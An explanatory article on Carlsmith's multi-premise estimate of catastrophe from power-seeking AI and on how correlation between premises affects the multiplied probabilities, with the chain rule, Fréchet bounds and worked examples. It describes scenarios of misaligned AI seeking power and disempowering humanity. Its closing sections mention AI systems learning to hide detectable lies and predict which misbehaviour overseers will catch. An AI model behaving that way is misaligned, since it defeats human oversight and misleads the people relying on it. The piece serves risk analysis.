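# Independence assumptions in multi-premise estimates of AI catastrophe, and the multiple-stage fallacy objection

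## What a multi-premise estimate of AI catastrophe is

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. There are no past cases from which to estimate the probability, so one common method is to break the argument for catastrophe into premises, give each a probability, and multiply these probabilities. The result is a multi-premise estimate.

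Critics and defenders of the method both discuss the multi-premise estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith set out six premises and arrived at a probability of about 5% that AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

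### The six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, named for three properties. They have *advanced* capability, which means they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They *plan*, making and carrying out plans toward objectives using a model of the world. They are also *strategically* aware, which means their model represents with reasonable accuracy what they would gain by getting and keeping power over humans.

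Here, an AI system is practically aligned if, on every input it will actually receive, it does not seek power in ways its designers did not intend. This is a weaker requirement than good behaviour on every physically possible input. A system with bad objectives can still meet it if monitoring or a lack of opportunity keeps the system from ever acting on them.

| Premise | Content, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's 2021 probability, given the premises above | Running product |
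|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Practically aligned APS systems are much harder to develop than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
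| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In full, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514, or 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

The timelines figure rests on his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not argue for in the report. He gives the incentives premise a 20% chance of being false, mostly because collections of modular, specialised systems might do the work people want done, so that planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful. On alignment difficulty, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would behave well on every possible input. He finds it much harder to judge how difficult this is for the inputs a system will actually meet, and he thinks that training strongly against visible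 power-seeking might go a long way. On disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) is far short of the end of human control, though he also thinks that a world which has reached that point is in serious trouble. He says he has not thought very much about the last premise.

### Degrees of belief and the chain rule

Each of these percentages is a degree of belief, not a frequency. It measures how confident Carlsmith is in a claim, from 0% (certainly false) to 100% (certainly true). Someone is 65% confident in a claim if they would be equally willing to bet on the claim or on drawing a white ball from an urn in which 65 of the 100 balls are white. Open Philanthropy sent the report to outside reviewers with a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which asks only for "a loose sense of your epistemic relationship to the claim" and explains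 that even rough probabilities are preferable to words like "plausible" or "significant risk". That seems right, because two readers can agree that a risk is significant while one has 2% in mind and the other 40%.

How confident someone is in one claim can depend on what else they suppose. Say the chance of snow tonight is 20%, and the morning train will run late with probability 70% if it snows and 10% if it does not. The 70% is a *conditional probability*, the probability of a late train on the assumption that it snows. It is written P(B|A), where A is snow, B is a late train, and the bar means "given". The *unconditional probability*, P(B), is the probability of a late train without any assumption about snow. It is the average of the 70% and the 10%, weighted by the chances of snow and no snow, which gives 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.22, or 22%.

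The probability that it snows *and* the train is late is 14%. In 1,000 such nights, it snows on about 200, and the train is late after 70% of those, or 140. The calculation is P(A) × P(B|A), or 0.20 × 0.70. Multiplying the chance of snow by the train's overall 22% chance of being late gives 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4%, which is too low because the train is late more often after snow. Multiplying unconditional probabilities is correct only under *independence*, when learning that one claim is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged. If the train were late 22% of the time whatever the weather, 4.4% would be correct.

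The same reasoning covers longer lists. By definition, P(B|A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A): the share of the A-cases in which B holds as well. It follows that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). To bring in another claim, C, treat "A and B" as a single claim and repeat the step:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

This is the *chain rule*, a theorem that extends to any number of claims. It does not require the claims to be independent, nor the earlier claims to cause the later ones or even come first in time. Starting from the train gives P(B) × P(A|B), which is about 0.22 × 0.636, or 14% again.

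Carlsmith writes his argument in this form. After each premise from incentives onward, he puts a bar and the numbers of the premises it assumes. His 65% for high-impact failures is therefore conditional on APS systems being feasible, people having strong reasons to build them, and aligned ones being much harder to make. He says this probability goes up "a lot" if he assumes the incentives and alignment-difficulty premises are true, because developers in such a world are probably building systems that would misbehave and that somebody is tempted to deploy anyway.

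The same 65% makes no sense as an unconditional probability. High-impact failures can happen only if the timelines premise is true, because a system that can't be built can't be deployed, and Carlsmith gives that premise 65% as well. An unconditional 65% for the failures would therefore mean that APS systems, once feasible, are *certain* to do a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith plainly does not believe.

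People can easily lose the conditional wording when they restate the argument. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad treats the premises as unconditional claims and notes the change in a footnote. This does no harm in a discussion of whether each premise is true. But a reader who assigned a probability to each restated premise by itself could not simply multiply those probabilities.

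### Reasons for splitting the argument

Splitting an estimate of catastrophe into premises is useful mainly because a single total hides where people disagree. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects reviewers' comments and their probabilities for each premise. Two of the reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, both reached a total of about 2%, but they disagreed sharply on the premises. Wallace gave the timelines premise 10% and the high-impact failures premise 95%, while the engineer gave them 90% and 10%. If APS systems arrived tomorrow and both reviewers kept their other numbers the same, Wallace's total would rise tenfold and the engineer's would rise by about a tenth.

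Some evidence from outside AI suggests that this kind of explicitness helps people settle disputes. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which calls for explicit probability models and uses Carlsmith's report as an illustration, describes a policy dispute in California in which using a model helped focus discussion on specific assumptions and options. Afterwards, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on the same plan. However, this is a single favourable case chosen by advocates of modelling, and organisations can agree on a plan without anyone getting the probabilities right.

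Splitting the argument into premises also makes its requirements easier to see. Carlsmith warns that people who forecast an AI takeover directly, or from very few premises, may not notice how many things have to happen together. On his account, people must deploy systems that they would have done better to hold back, and then every attempt at correction must fail, even though the world has already suffered enormous damage and has strong reason to act.

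Readers can put in their own numbers, and Carlsmith encourages those with a different forecast of AI progress to do so. Someone who is sure that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 can replace Carlsmith's 65% with 100%, keep his other numbers, and get 7.9%. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah filled in all six premises without looking at Carlsmith's figures and, as Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3%. Shah then decided that the number for high-impact failures had been too low and raised the estimate to about 4%. Shah attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate mostly to greater optimism about possible remedies, and called it tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

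### How firm the numbers are

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith calls his 5% estimate "highly-unstable" and says that his central figure moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also thinks his premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market, so two people can give the same premise different numbers because they understand it differently.

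The whole picture seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who already worry about it, and he expects this to bias his judgement in ways that are hard to correct. He says he tried, hazily, to allow for both doubts in his figures. He lists three possible biases in the multi-step format as well: people may not fully imagine the earlier premises as true, the number of premises may affect the answer, and the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false.

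In May 2022, he added a note to the report raising his total for power-seeking AI by 2070 from the well-known 5%, which he gave in April 2021, to above 10%. The note has no new numbers for the individual premises, which is a pity, because much of the reason for having premises is to show where a view comes from. Raising both alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 56% would be enough to pass 10%, but so would many other changes, so a reader cannot tell which premises moved.

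A more recent estimate does better in this respect. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins (2026) explains why the estimate rose from 3.38% in about a year ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of AI catastrophe). Robins reviews the steps separately, so readers who disagree can at least see which one to dispute. Robins puts 30% on developers catching a rogue superintelligence in time, and reports elsewhere that the past year brought no substantial reason to change the earlier number.

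Carlsmith's later figures are for different claims, so they are not directly comparable with his earlier ones. In March 2023, Carlsmith (2023), in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, put the chance that he lives to see AI systems permanently disempower the human species at "greater than 10%". This estimate replaces the 2070 deadline with his lifetime and leaves out the further step from disempowerment to catastrophe. His most recent figure is from 3 November 2025, when *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. This figure has no deadline or list of premises. "Double-digit" could mean 10% or 90%, so it is hard to tell from the figure whether he had become more worried since 2022, although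 he writes that a year of working through the most promising safety plan he knows of had made him more pessimistic.

### Two questions about the product

A sceptic about the 5.1% might object separately to the multiplication and to the numbers being multiplied. Checking whether the multiplication is valid takes probability theory but no knowledge of AI. If each figure is conditional on all the premises before it, then by the chain rule the product is the probability that all six premises are true.

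To estimate the probability of disempowerment, Carlsmith had to imagine a world in which misaligned systems are at large and have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then judge what would happen next. That world is very different from the one he was living in, and it is not obvious that anyone makes such judgments well. Ben Garfinkel, another of the reviewers, gave probabilities for the separate premises that implied a total of 0.4%. In a comment on the published reviews, Garfinkel wrote that this was a surprise and that a direct guess would have been closer to a couple of percent. At least one of these estimates must be wrong, and multiplying the probabilities cannot show which.

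## How correlation between premises changes the product

Carlsmith's premises plainly bear on one another, but their probabilities can still be multiplied because he estimates each premise conditional on the earlier ones. The chain rule holds exactly for such probabilities, however strongly the premises are correlated. If the probabilities were unconditional, multiplying them could produce a very large error.

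Two premises are *positively correlated* if one being true makes the other more probable, and *negatively correlated* if it makes the other less probable. Correlation is symmetric, even when only one premise causally affects the other. In the earlier example, a late train is 3.2 times as probable on a snowy night as on an average night (70% against 22%). Snow is also 3.2 times as probable on a night with a late train (64% against 20%), although late trains do not cause snow.

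### Conditional inputs

Snow and late trains are strongly correlated, but the chain rule still gave the right answer of 14% because the 70% is how often the train is late *on snowy nights*. That figure already includes snow's full effect on the trains, so correcting the product for correlation would count the same effect twice.

So to fault Carlsmith's estimate, a critic who points out that his premises are correlated must also argue that one of his conditional probabilities is wrong. For example, 40% may well be too low for disempowerment in a world where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. That is a claim about AI and about how governments and companies would respond, and the multiplication is valid whether or not it is true.

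Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the same rule with two factors. They multiply the probability of a civilisation-scale AI-related catastrophe by the probability that, given such a catastrophe, humanity suffers a permanent loss. They write that this "requires no independence assumption" and call the formula an accounting identity rather than a risk estimate. That seems right, since the identity holds even for badly chosen numbers.

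Their paper also includes a case where multiplication can give the wrong answer even though every input is conditional on something. They distinguish three kinds of permanent loss: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Suppose that, given a catastrophe, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding each of these. (The 80% is only for illustration, as Sienicki and Sienicki give no figures.) Multiplying gives a 51% chance of avoiding all three. But if the same fifth of catastrophes caused all three losses, the true figure would be 80%. Each 80% is conditional on the catastrophe but not on avoiding the other two losses, which may have the same causes. To use the chain rule, one would need the chance of avoiding collapse given the catastrophe *and* no extinction, and then the chance of avoiding disempowerment given the catastrophe, no extinction and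 no collapse.

### Unconditional inputs

If someone multiplies unconditional probabilities instead, there is a simple expression for how far off the answer is. With two premises, the true probability divided by the product is P(B|A)/P(B). For the train this is 0.70/0.22, or about 3.2, which is how many times larger 14% is than 4.4%. In a longer list, every premise after the first contributes a ratio of this kind:

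true probability ÷ product = P(B|A)/P(B) × P(C|A and B)/P(C) × …

Each ratio is the factor by which a premise's probability changes when the earlier premises are true. The product of the unconditional probabilities is too low if the ratios are above 1 and too high if they are below 1.

We can approximate one of these ratios from figures in Carlsmith's report. In an appendix, he gives a shorter version of his argument that omits the incentives premise. There he gives alignment difficulty a 35% probability, assuming only that APS systems are feasible, compared with 40% when he also assumes strong incentives to build them. He explains that without strong incentives, a misaligned system is less likely to be attractive enough for anyone to deploy.

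Carlsmith gives strong incentives an 80% chance, so his 35% for alignment difficulty should be a weighted average of the 40% he gives with strong incentives and a lower figure without them. That lower figure is 15%, because 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35. His figures therefore make alignment difficulty well over twice as probable with strong incentives as without them. Yet if he had mistakenly used 35% in the six-premise product, the total would have fallen only from 5.1% to 4.5%. That error is small next to the other uncertainties in his estimate, but correcting five such errors, each by a factor of about 1.14, would nearly double the answer.

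A much larger ratio appears when one premise contains another. In Carlsmith's argument, the disempowerment premise is about the same power-seeking as the high-impact failures premise, so it cannot be true unless the failures happen. The running product of his estimates is 13.5% up to the failures and 5.4% up to disempowerment. Someone who broadly agrees with him might therefore give a 13.5% probability that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 and, as a separate estimate, a 5.4% probability that they do so and go on to disempower humanity. The second estimate is already the probability that both happen. Multiplying the two gives 0.7%, which counts twice the possibility that the failures never occur.

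### Limits on the joint probability

The unconditional probabilities of a set of premises determine only a range for the probability that all of them are true. Imagine a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets. Premise A is true if one of 70 particular tickets wins, and premise B is true if one of 80 wins. At most 70 tickets can make both true, since only 70 make A true. 30 tickets make A false and 20 make B false, so at most 50 make either false, and at least 50 make both true. The probability that both premises are true is therefore between 50% and 70%. Under independence it would be 56%.

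The same reasoning works for any number of premises, n. The probability that all of them are true is

- at least the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative, and
- at most the smallest of their probabilities.

Kreinovich and Baral (2016), in *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic*, give a short proof of these limits, known as the Fréchet inequalities. They add that every value between the limits is possible for the same separate probabilities. In their example, two events each have a probability of 50%. The probability that both happen is 25% if they are independent, 50% if they always occur together, and 0% if each occurs exactly when the other does not. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole--Frechet Bounds* (2025) extends the limits to the probability that at least a given number of the events happen, which would be useful for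 an outcome that needs most but not all of the premises.

Carlsmith presents his six numbers as conditional probabilities. If they were unconditional instead, the probability that all six premises are true could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. The lower limit is 0% because the numbers add up to 3.85, and subtracting 5 gives a negative number. The upper limit is 40%, the smallest of the six.

The joint probability would be 0% if, for instance, alignment difficulty and disempowerment were never true together, which is possible because each has a probability of only 40%. It would be 40% if those two premises were always true together and the other four were true whenever they were. Someone who had only the six unconditional probabilities could therefore rule out only a joint probability above 40%. If the numbers are conditional, as Carlsmith intends, the joint probability must be 5.1%.

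The range is narrower when the premises are nearly certain. If six premises each have an unconditional probability of 99%, the limits are 94% and 99%, and the product is 94.1%, so correlation matters little. At 90% each, the limits are 40% and 90%, with a product of 53%. At 70% each, they are 0% and 70%, with a product of 11.8%. Most of Carlsmith's numbers are between 40% and 80%, and if unconditional probabilities were that low, the chance that all six premises hold would depend largely on the correlations.

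### A model with two worlds

The limits come from extreme arrangements, but a more moderate example also produces a large error. Suppose the world is in one of two equally probable states, and nobody knows which. Each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true in one state and a 50% chance in the other. The premises are independent within each state, so once the state is known, learning that one premise is true doesn't change the probability of the others.

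The two states differ in a *shared factor*, which is a fact about the world, or about whose model of it is right, that affects the probability of several premises. The 90% state might be the one where a pessimistic account of some danger is broadly correct.

Each premise has a probability of 90% in one state and 50% in the other, and the states are equally probable, so its unconditional probability is 70%. Multiplying the six unconditional probabilities gives 0.7⁶, or 11.8%. But all six premises are true with probability 0.9⁶ = 53.1% in the first state and 0.5⁶ = 1.6% in the second. The true joint probability is the average of these, 27.4%, which is 2.3 times the product of the unconditional probabilities.

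The chain rule also gives 27.4% if the inputs are the correct conditional probabilities. These rise along the list because each true premise is evidence for the 90% state. In 1,000 cases split evenly between the two states, the first premise is true in 450 of the 500 cases in the 90% state and in 250 of the others, or 700 in total. Of those 700 cases, 450 (64%) are in the 90% state, so the probability of the next premise is 0.64 × 0.90 + 0.36 × 0.50, or about 76%. Repeating this step gives the rest of the table.

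| Premise | Probability of the 90% state, given the earlier premises | Correct conditional probability | True probability that all premises so far are true | Product of 70% figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 64% | 76% | 53% | 49% |
| 3 | 76% | 81% | 42.7% | 34.3% |
| 4 | 85% | 84% | 35.9% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 91% | 87% | 31.1% | 16.8% |
| 6 | 95% | 88% | 27.4% | 11.8% |

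None of the conditional probabilities looks remarkable. Someone who wrote down 70% for the sixth premise, where the correct figure is 88%, would not seem to be making a gross mistake. The answer still comes out less than half as large as it should, because the shortfalls multiply. (Whether people actually make the right adjustment when they imagine the earlier premises coming true is an empirical question, which needs other evidence.)

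The correlation leaves the probability of each premise unchanged, so on average 4.2 of the six are still true. But the premises now tend to be true together or false together, so the probability that all six are *false* also rises, from 0.07% under independence to 0.8%.

The error also grows with the number of premises. With 20 premises of the same kind, the true joint probability is 6.1%, while 0.7²⁰ is 0.08%, about 76 times too low. By then the probability of each new premise, given that the earlier ones held, has levelled off just below 90%, because even someone certain of being in the 90% state would give each premise a 10% chance of failing. The joint probability can therefore be small despite strong positive correlation, if the list is long and each premise remains uncertain even given the earlier ones.

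In *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a fictional dialogue about AI alignment, a character imagines that someone has split a claim whose correct probability is 90% into 24 sub-claims, all of which must be true. A person who gives each sub-claim 95% and assumes independence will conclude that the claim has a probability of only 29%. To get back to 90% under independence, each sub-claim would need a probability of about 99.6%. The character takes the need for such extreme numbers as a clue that the sub-claims are not independent.

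Correlation between premises does not remove the need for extreme probabilities. For example, 24 sub-claims can each have an unconditional probability of 95% and still all be true with probability 90%. The first factor in the chain rule is then 95%, and the other 23 conditional probabilities must average about 99.8%. Someone who correctly allows for the correlation will therefore have to write down a long series of near-certainties, which may look overconfident to anyone who reads them one at a time.

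### Perfect correlation

The error is most extreme when a single fact settles every premise. Suppose a jar contains only red, only green or only blue jelly beans, each with probability 1/3, and somebody draws 100 beans. Before the draws, each bean has a 1/3 probability of being blue. Multiplying these probabilities gives (1/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, but the true probability that all 100 are blue is 1/3. If the first bean is blue, the rest must be too, so the other 99 conditional probabilities in the chain rule are all 1.

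No case involving premises about AI is this clean, but similar cases in financial markets have lost investors money. The notes *Math BayesTheorem* work through an example from *The Signal and the Noise*, a book by the forecaster Nate Silver. A pool contains five securities, each with a 5% chance of default, and an investor loses a bet only if all five default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of losing is 0.00003%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all five default or none does, it is 5%, or 160,000 times higher. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders in pooled mortgages relied on estimates like the smaller one, although borrowers tend to default together when house prices fall.

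Correlation has the opposite effect on a bet that the investor loses if *any* of the five securities defaults. The chance of losing is 22.6% if the defaults are independent and 5% if they are perfectly correlated. The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether an outcome needs every item in a list to happen or only one.

### When dependence lowers the answer

For the six premises in the two-world model and for the 100 blue jelly beans, multiplying unconditional probabilities gave too low a figure. When the correlation is negative, the same method gives too high a figure. For example, each of four cards drawn from a full pack without replacement has an unconditional 1/13 chance of being an ace. Multiplying these chances gives (1/13)⁴, or 1 in 28,561. But each ace drawn leaves fewer aces in the pack, so the conditional probabilities fall: 4/52, 3/51, 2/50 and 1/49. Their product is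 1 in 270,725, so the unconditional calculation overstates the probability of four aces by a factor of more than nine.

A shared factor can also make the true probability lower than the product. This happens in the earlier example of two equally probable states of the world if three of the six premises have a 90% chance in the first state and 50% in the second, while the other three have a 50% chance in the first and 90% in the second. Each premise still has an unconditional probability of 70%, so the product is still 11.8%. But in either state, three premises are at 90% and three are at 50%, so the probability that all six are true is 0.9³ × 0.5³ = 9.1%.

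If the first three premises are the ones that go together, the correct conditional probabilities are about 70%, 76%, 81%, 56%, 59% and 64%. They rise at first, as in the original model, but drop sharply at the fourth premise because the common factor that makes the first three more likely makes the others less likely. An estimator who noticed only that the premises depended on a common factor, and raised all the later probabilities to allow for it, would move the answer in the wrong direction. The estimator also needs to know whether the factor raises or lowers the probability of each premise.

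With three or more premises, positive and negative correlations can cancel, so that the product of the individual probabilities is right even though the premises are not independent. This would be a coincidence and can't be relied on. It cannot happen with two premises, because the product is then right only if P(B|A) equals P(B), which means the premises are independent.

Checking that every pair of premises is independent does not justify multiplying all their probabilities either. *A Course on Elementary Probability Theory* (2017) gives an example from the mathematician Sergei Bernstein in which someone picks at random from four cards numbered 112, 121, 211 and 222. The claims that the first digit is 2, that the second digit is 2, and that the third digit is 2 each have a probability of 50%. Any two of them are true together with probability 25%, since only the card 222 has a 2 in both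 places, so every pair is independent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5%, but the probability that all three claims are true is 25%, because the card must be 222 if any two of its digits are 2.

With the same four cards, the claims that the first, second and third digits are 1 also have a probability of 50% each, and every pair is again independent. But the probability that all three are true is 0%, because no card is 111. The difference comes entirely from the final conditional probability, P(C|A and B), which is 100% for the 2s and 0% for the 1s.

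## Why the premises of the AI argument may rise and fall together

Premises about AI can be correlated because one cause in the world affects several of them, because the same evidence bears on several, or because a habit of thought shapes how one person judges several.

The pace of AI progress, for example, affects several premises at once. If AI systems go from matching human experts to far surpassing them within a few months, researchers will have little time to learn how to align the stronger systems, developers will deploy them with little experience, and governments will have little time to react when something goes wrong. Rapid progress would therefore raise the probability of three of Carlsmith's premises: alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment.

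In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, cites the world's response to COVID-19 as a reason to expect two things: that people will deploy AI systems despite clear signs of danger, and that they will learn nothing from an early AI disaster. The pandemic is evidence about how institutions behave under pressure, though it causes neither outcome. Anyone who came to think better of the pandemic response than Soares does should therefore become more optimistic on both points.

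*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), an analysis on the online forum LessWrong, gives examples of habits of thought that can affect how someone judges several premises. Someone who expects sudden jumps in most areas of life will tend to think both that alignment is hard, because AI systems may change abruptly as they improve, and that a takeover would succeed, because their abilities may leap ahead. Someone who thinks incentives are powerful will tend to expect both strong incentives to build APS systems and reckless deployment.

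Causes and evidence are good reasons to change a conditional probability, but a habit of thought may be a mistake that affects every answer. If each of Carlsmith's six figures were too high by a factor of 1.1, an error that would be hard to notice in any one of them, the product would be too high by a factor of 1.77.

Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end figures for his premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. Sampling from distributions over the probabilities gave a narrower range, but he notes that this misses certain correlations. When the draws are independent, a low figure for one premise often comes with a high figure for another, and they partly cancel. If the same outlook determines every figure, the figures are low together or high together, so totals near the ends of the range are more likely than under independent sampling.

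### The shared factors that Soares and Carlsmith discussed

Soares argued that if the first stages of a predicted story come true, some underlying force probably links all the stages, so the later ones become much more probable. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested three such factors: a fast or concentrated take-off, general civilizational incompetence, and "Eliezer is right about stuff in general".

*Take-off* is the transition from AI somewhat more advanced than today's to AI far more capable and dangerous. In Carlsmith's terms, it is fast if it happens very quickly, and concentrated if it leaves one actor with much more powerful AI than anyone else. It can be fast without being concentrated if all the leading developers advance quickly together. A fast take-off leaves little time to learn from *warning shots*, meaning misbehaviour by weaker systems that people can still correct. A concentrated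 take-off removes rivals, some with aligned AI systems, who might have contained a misaligned system.

Soares adds that very few systems will be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone. AI that is improving quickly might pass through that range of capability in a weekend. If so, the high-impact failures premise and the disempowerment premise describe nearly the same event, and 40% for disempowerment given the failures is much too low. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to this and had been considering revising the figure. But he argues in his report that serious risks remain without a fast or concentrated take-off, for example if many misaligned systems gradually come to control most economic and scientific activity. Take-off speed can therefore make several premises more probable without determining whether any of them is true.

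It is harder to tell whether incompetence raises or lowers the risk. Soares imagines developers who find an AI system drawing up plans to kill all humans, retrain it until the plans no longer appear, and then deploy it. Developers like these could fail at alignment even if it were not especially hard. But as Carlsmith points out, some kinds of incompetence reduce the risk. People may be irrationally suspicious of a strange new technology, overreact to small accidents and regulate it heavily, as has happened with nuclear power. Anyone who treats incompetence as a shared factor needs to specify whether it means recklessness or excessive caution, since the two change the probabilities of the premises in opposite directions.

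Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is nearly certain that AI built with current methods would kill everyone. His model predicts trouble at almost every step, so each early prediction that comes true is a reason to trust the model more and raise the probabilities of the later steps. Carlsmith sketched a two-step version of the argument: artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, and the pessimists at MIRI are right about what happens next.

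A premise that turns out to be true supports Yudkowsky's model more if fewer of the people who disagree with him expected it. Many optimists also expect very capable AI by 2070, so confirming the timelines premise should raise confidence in his model over theirs only slightly. Confirming the high-impact failures premise, that misaligned systems cause a trillion dollars of damage, should raise it much more, because fewer optimists expect it.

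Despite these factors, Carlsmith regards the arrival of AI by 2070, the difficulty of alignment and humanity's failure to cope as importantly separate claims, and thinks reasonable people can have largely uncorrelated doubts about them.

### Timelines and the ease of alignment

Carlsmith calls the absolute ease of alignment "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense" with timelines and with the quality of society's response. How hard it intrinsically is to control what a powerful AI system aims at presumably depends on how such systems work, not on when somebody builds one. He therefore thinks the best candidates for a link are evidential, such as Yudkowsky turning out to be right about both.

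One of Soares's answers seems to suggest the opposite. Carlsmith asked him how his numbers would change if AGI came after 2070. According to a summary by Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger, Soares would give humanity much better odds. Soares had put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 77% or more, and had written that most of the chance of survival came from having more time than expected.

The two views are compatible if we separate how hard the problem is from whether people solve it in time. A problem that takes 40 years of research is equally hard whenever AGI arrives, but people are more likely to have solved it by 2090 than by 2040. Carlsmith's alignment-difficulty premise depends on both, because research done before AGI arrives affects how hard aligned systems are to build. He remarks that 50 years is a long time to make progress. The timing of AGI can therefore affect the premise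 even if it doesn't affect the problem's intrinsic difficulty.

Soares may also have answered this way because he might trust his other pessimistic predictions less if AGI arrived after 2070. He gave only a 15% chance that AGI would not be feasible by then, so a later arrival would show that his picture of AI was wrong somewhere. The summary gives no figure and does not separate this effect from the benefit of extra research time.

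Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, makes a more detailed case for a causal link. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. If each improvement in AI is harder to achieve, timelines are longer and take-off is also slower. A slower take-off gives institutions more warning and makes it easier to use weaker, trusted systems to monitor stronger ones. Longer timelines also allow more years of safety research. For these reasons, Forethought considers an AI takeover less likely on longer timelines.

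The note also gives what it calls the most convincing counterargument. Today's systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them a good understanding of human values. Systems trained from scratch to win strategy games would probably be much harder to align. If AI arrives soon, it is more likely to resemble today's systems, so short timelines could go with *easier* alignment.

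All three of Forethought's dates are before 2070, so Carlsmith's timelines premise would be true in each case. His 40% for alignment difficulty therefore has to be an average over all the possible arrival dates before 2070, weighted by likelihood. A reader who now expects AI much sooner than Carlsmith did may need to change that average as well as the 65% for timelines. Raising the 65% to 100% and changing nothing else, which gives 7.9%, is correct only if the expected arrival date within that period doesn't affect the probabilities of the later premises.

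### How shared evidence changes the answer

The chain rule is the same whether premises are linked by a cause or by evidence. The two-world model gives each of six premises a 90% probability in the worse world and 50% in the other. If the two worlds are equally probable at first, and a new study's result is 7/3 times as probable in the worse world, the result raises the probability of being in that world to 70%.

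| | Worse world at 50% | Worse world at 70% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional probability of each premise | 70% | 78% | 1.11 |
| True probability that all six are true | 27.4% | 37.7% | 1.38 |
| Product under independence | 11.8% | 22.5% | 1.91 |

The new joint probability is 0.70 × 53.1% + 0.30 × 1.6%, or 37.7%. Almost all of it comes from the worse world, so it rises nearly in proportion to the chance of being in that world, which has gone up by a factor of 1.4. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities instead gives 0.78⁶, or 22.5%. The study raises the probability of each of the six premises by a factor of 1.11, and this multiplication counts the six increases as if each came from separate evidence.

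So assuming independence makes the estimate too low both before and after the study, but it also makes the study look far more important than it is. The estimate nearly doubles when it should rise by 38%. Good news is exaggerated in the same way. If the chance of the worse world falls from 50% to 30%, the true joint probability falls from 27.4% to 17.0%, a drop of 38%, while the product under independence falls from 11.8% to 5.7%, a drop of more than half. Someone whose estimate swings sharply after a single result may have counted that result several times.

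### Failures that might prevent later ones

Links between steps can also make catastrophe less likely. The most plausible example is a destructive AI failure that frightens people into an effective response. Carlsmith describes a scenario in which a rogue AI system crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon. People stop it by turning off the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He can readily imagine this leading to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb each other's large computing clusters. Disempowerment might then be less likely than if the disaster had never happened. He cites the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters, as precedents.

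His premises about high-impact failures and disempowerment are still positively correlated, because disempowerment cannot happen without the failures. Disempowerment is negatively correlated with a narrower event, a failure that people notice *and contain*. That possibility is one reason he gives disempowerment 40% instead of something higher, so lowering the product again to allow for an effective response would count it twice.

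Even a contained failure would be evidence that alignment is hard and that developers deploy dangerous systems anyway, so it could raise the overall risk estimate unless the response was good enough to outweigh this. Soares expects the response to be poor. He describes COVID-19 as a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics and predicts that it will not even stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Only a small number of academics defend that research, whereas huge business interests support AI. Carlsmith found this example "fairly compelling". Soares granted that a disaster that killed about 50 million people might change minds, but he thinks this is unlikely because the system would have to be powerful enough to do that much harm and no more.

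Carlsmith's report gives reasons to doubt that warnings will be enough. Penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so warning shots may become rarer even if alignment has not improved. Some developers may also continue despite the warnings, because they think the risk is lower than others do or because they are willing to accept it.

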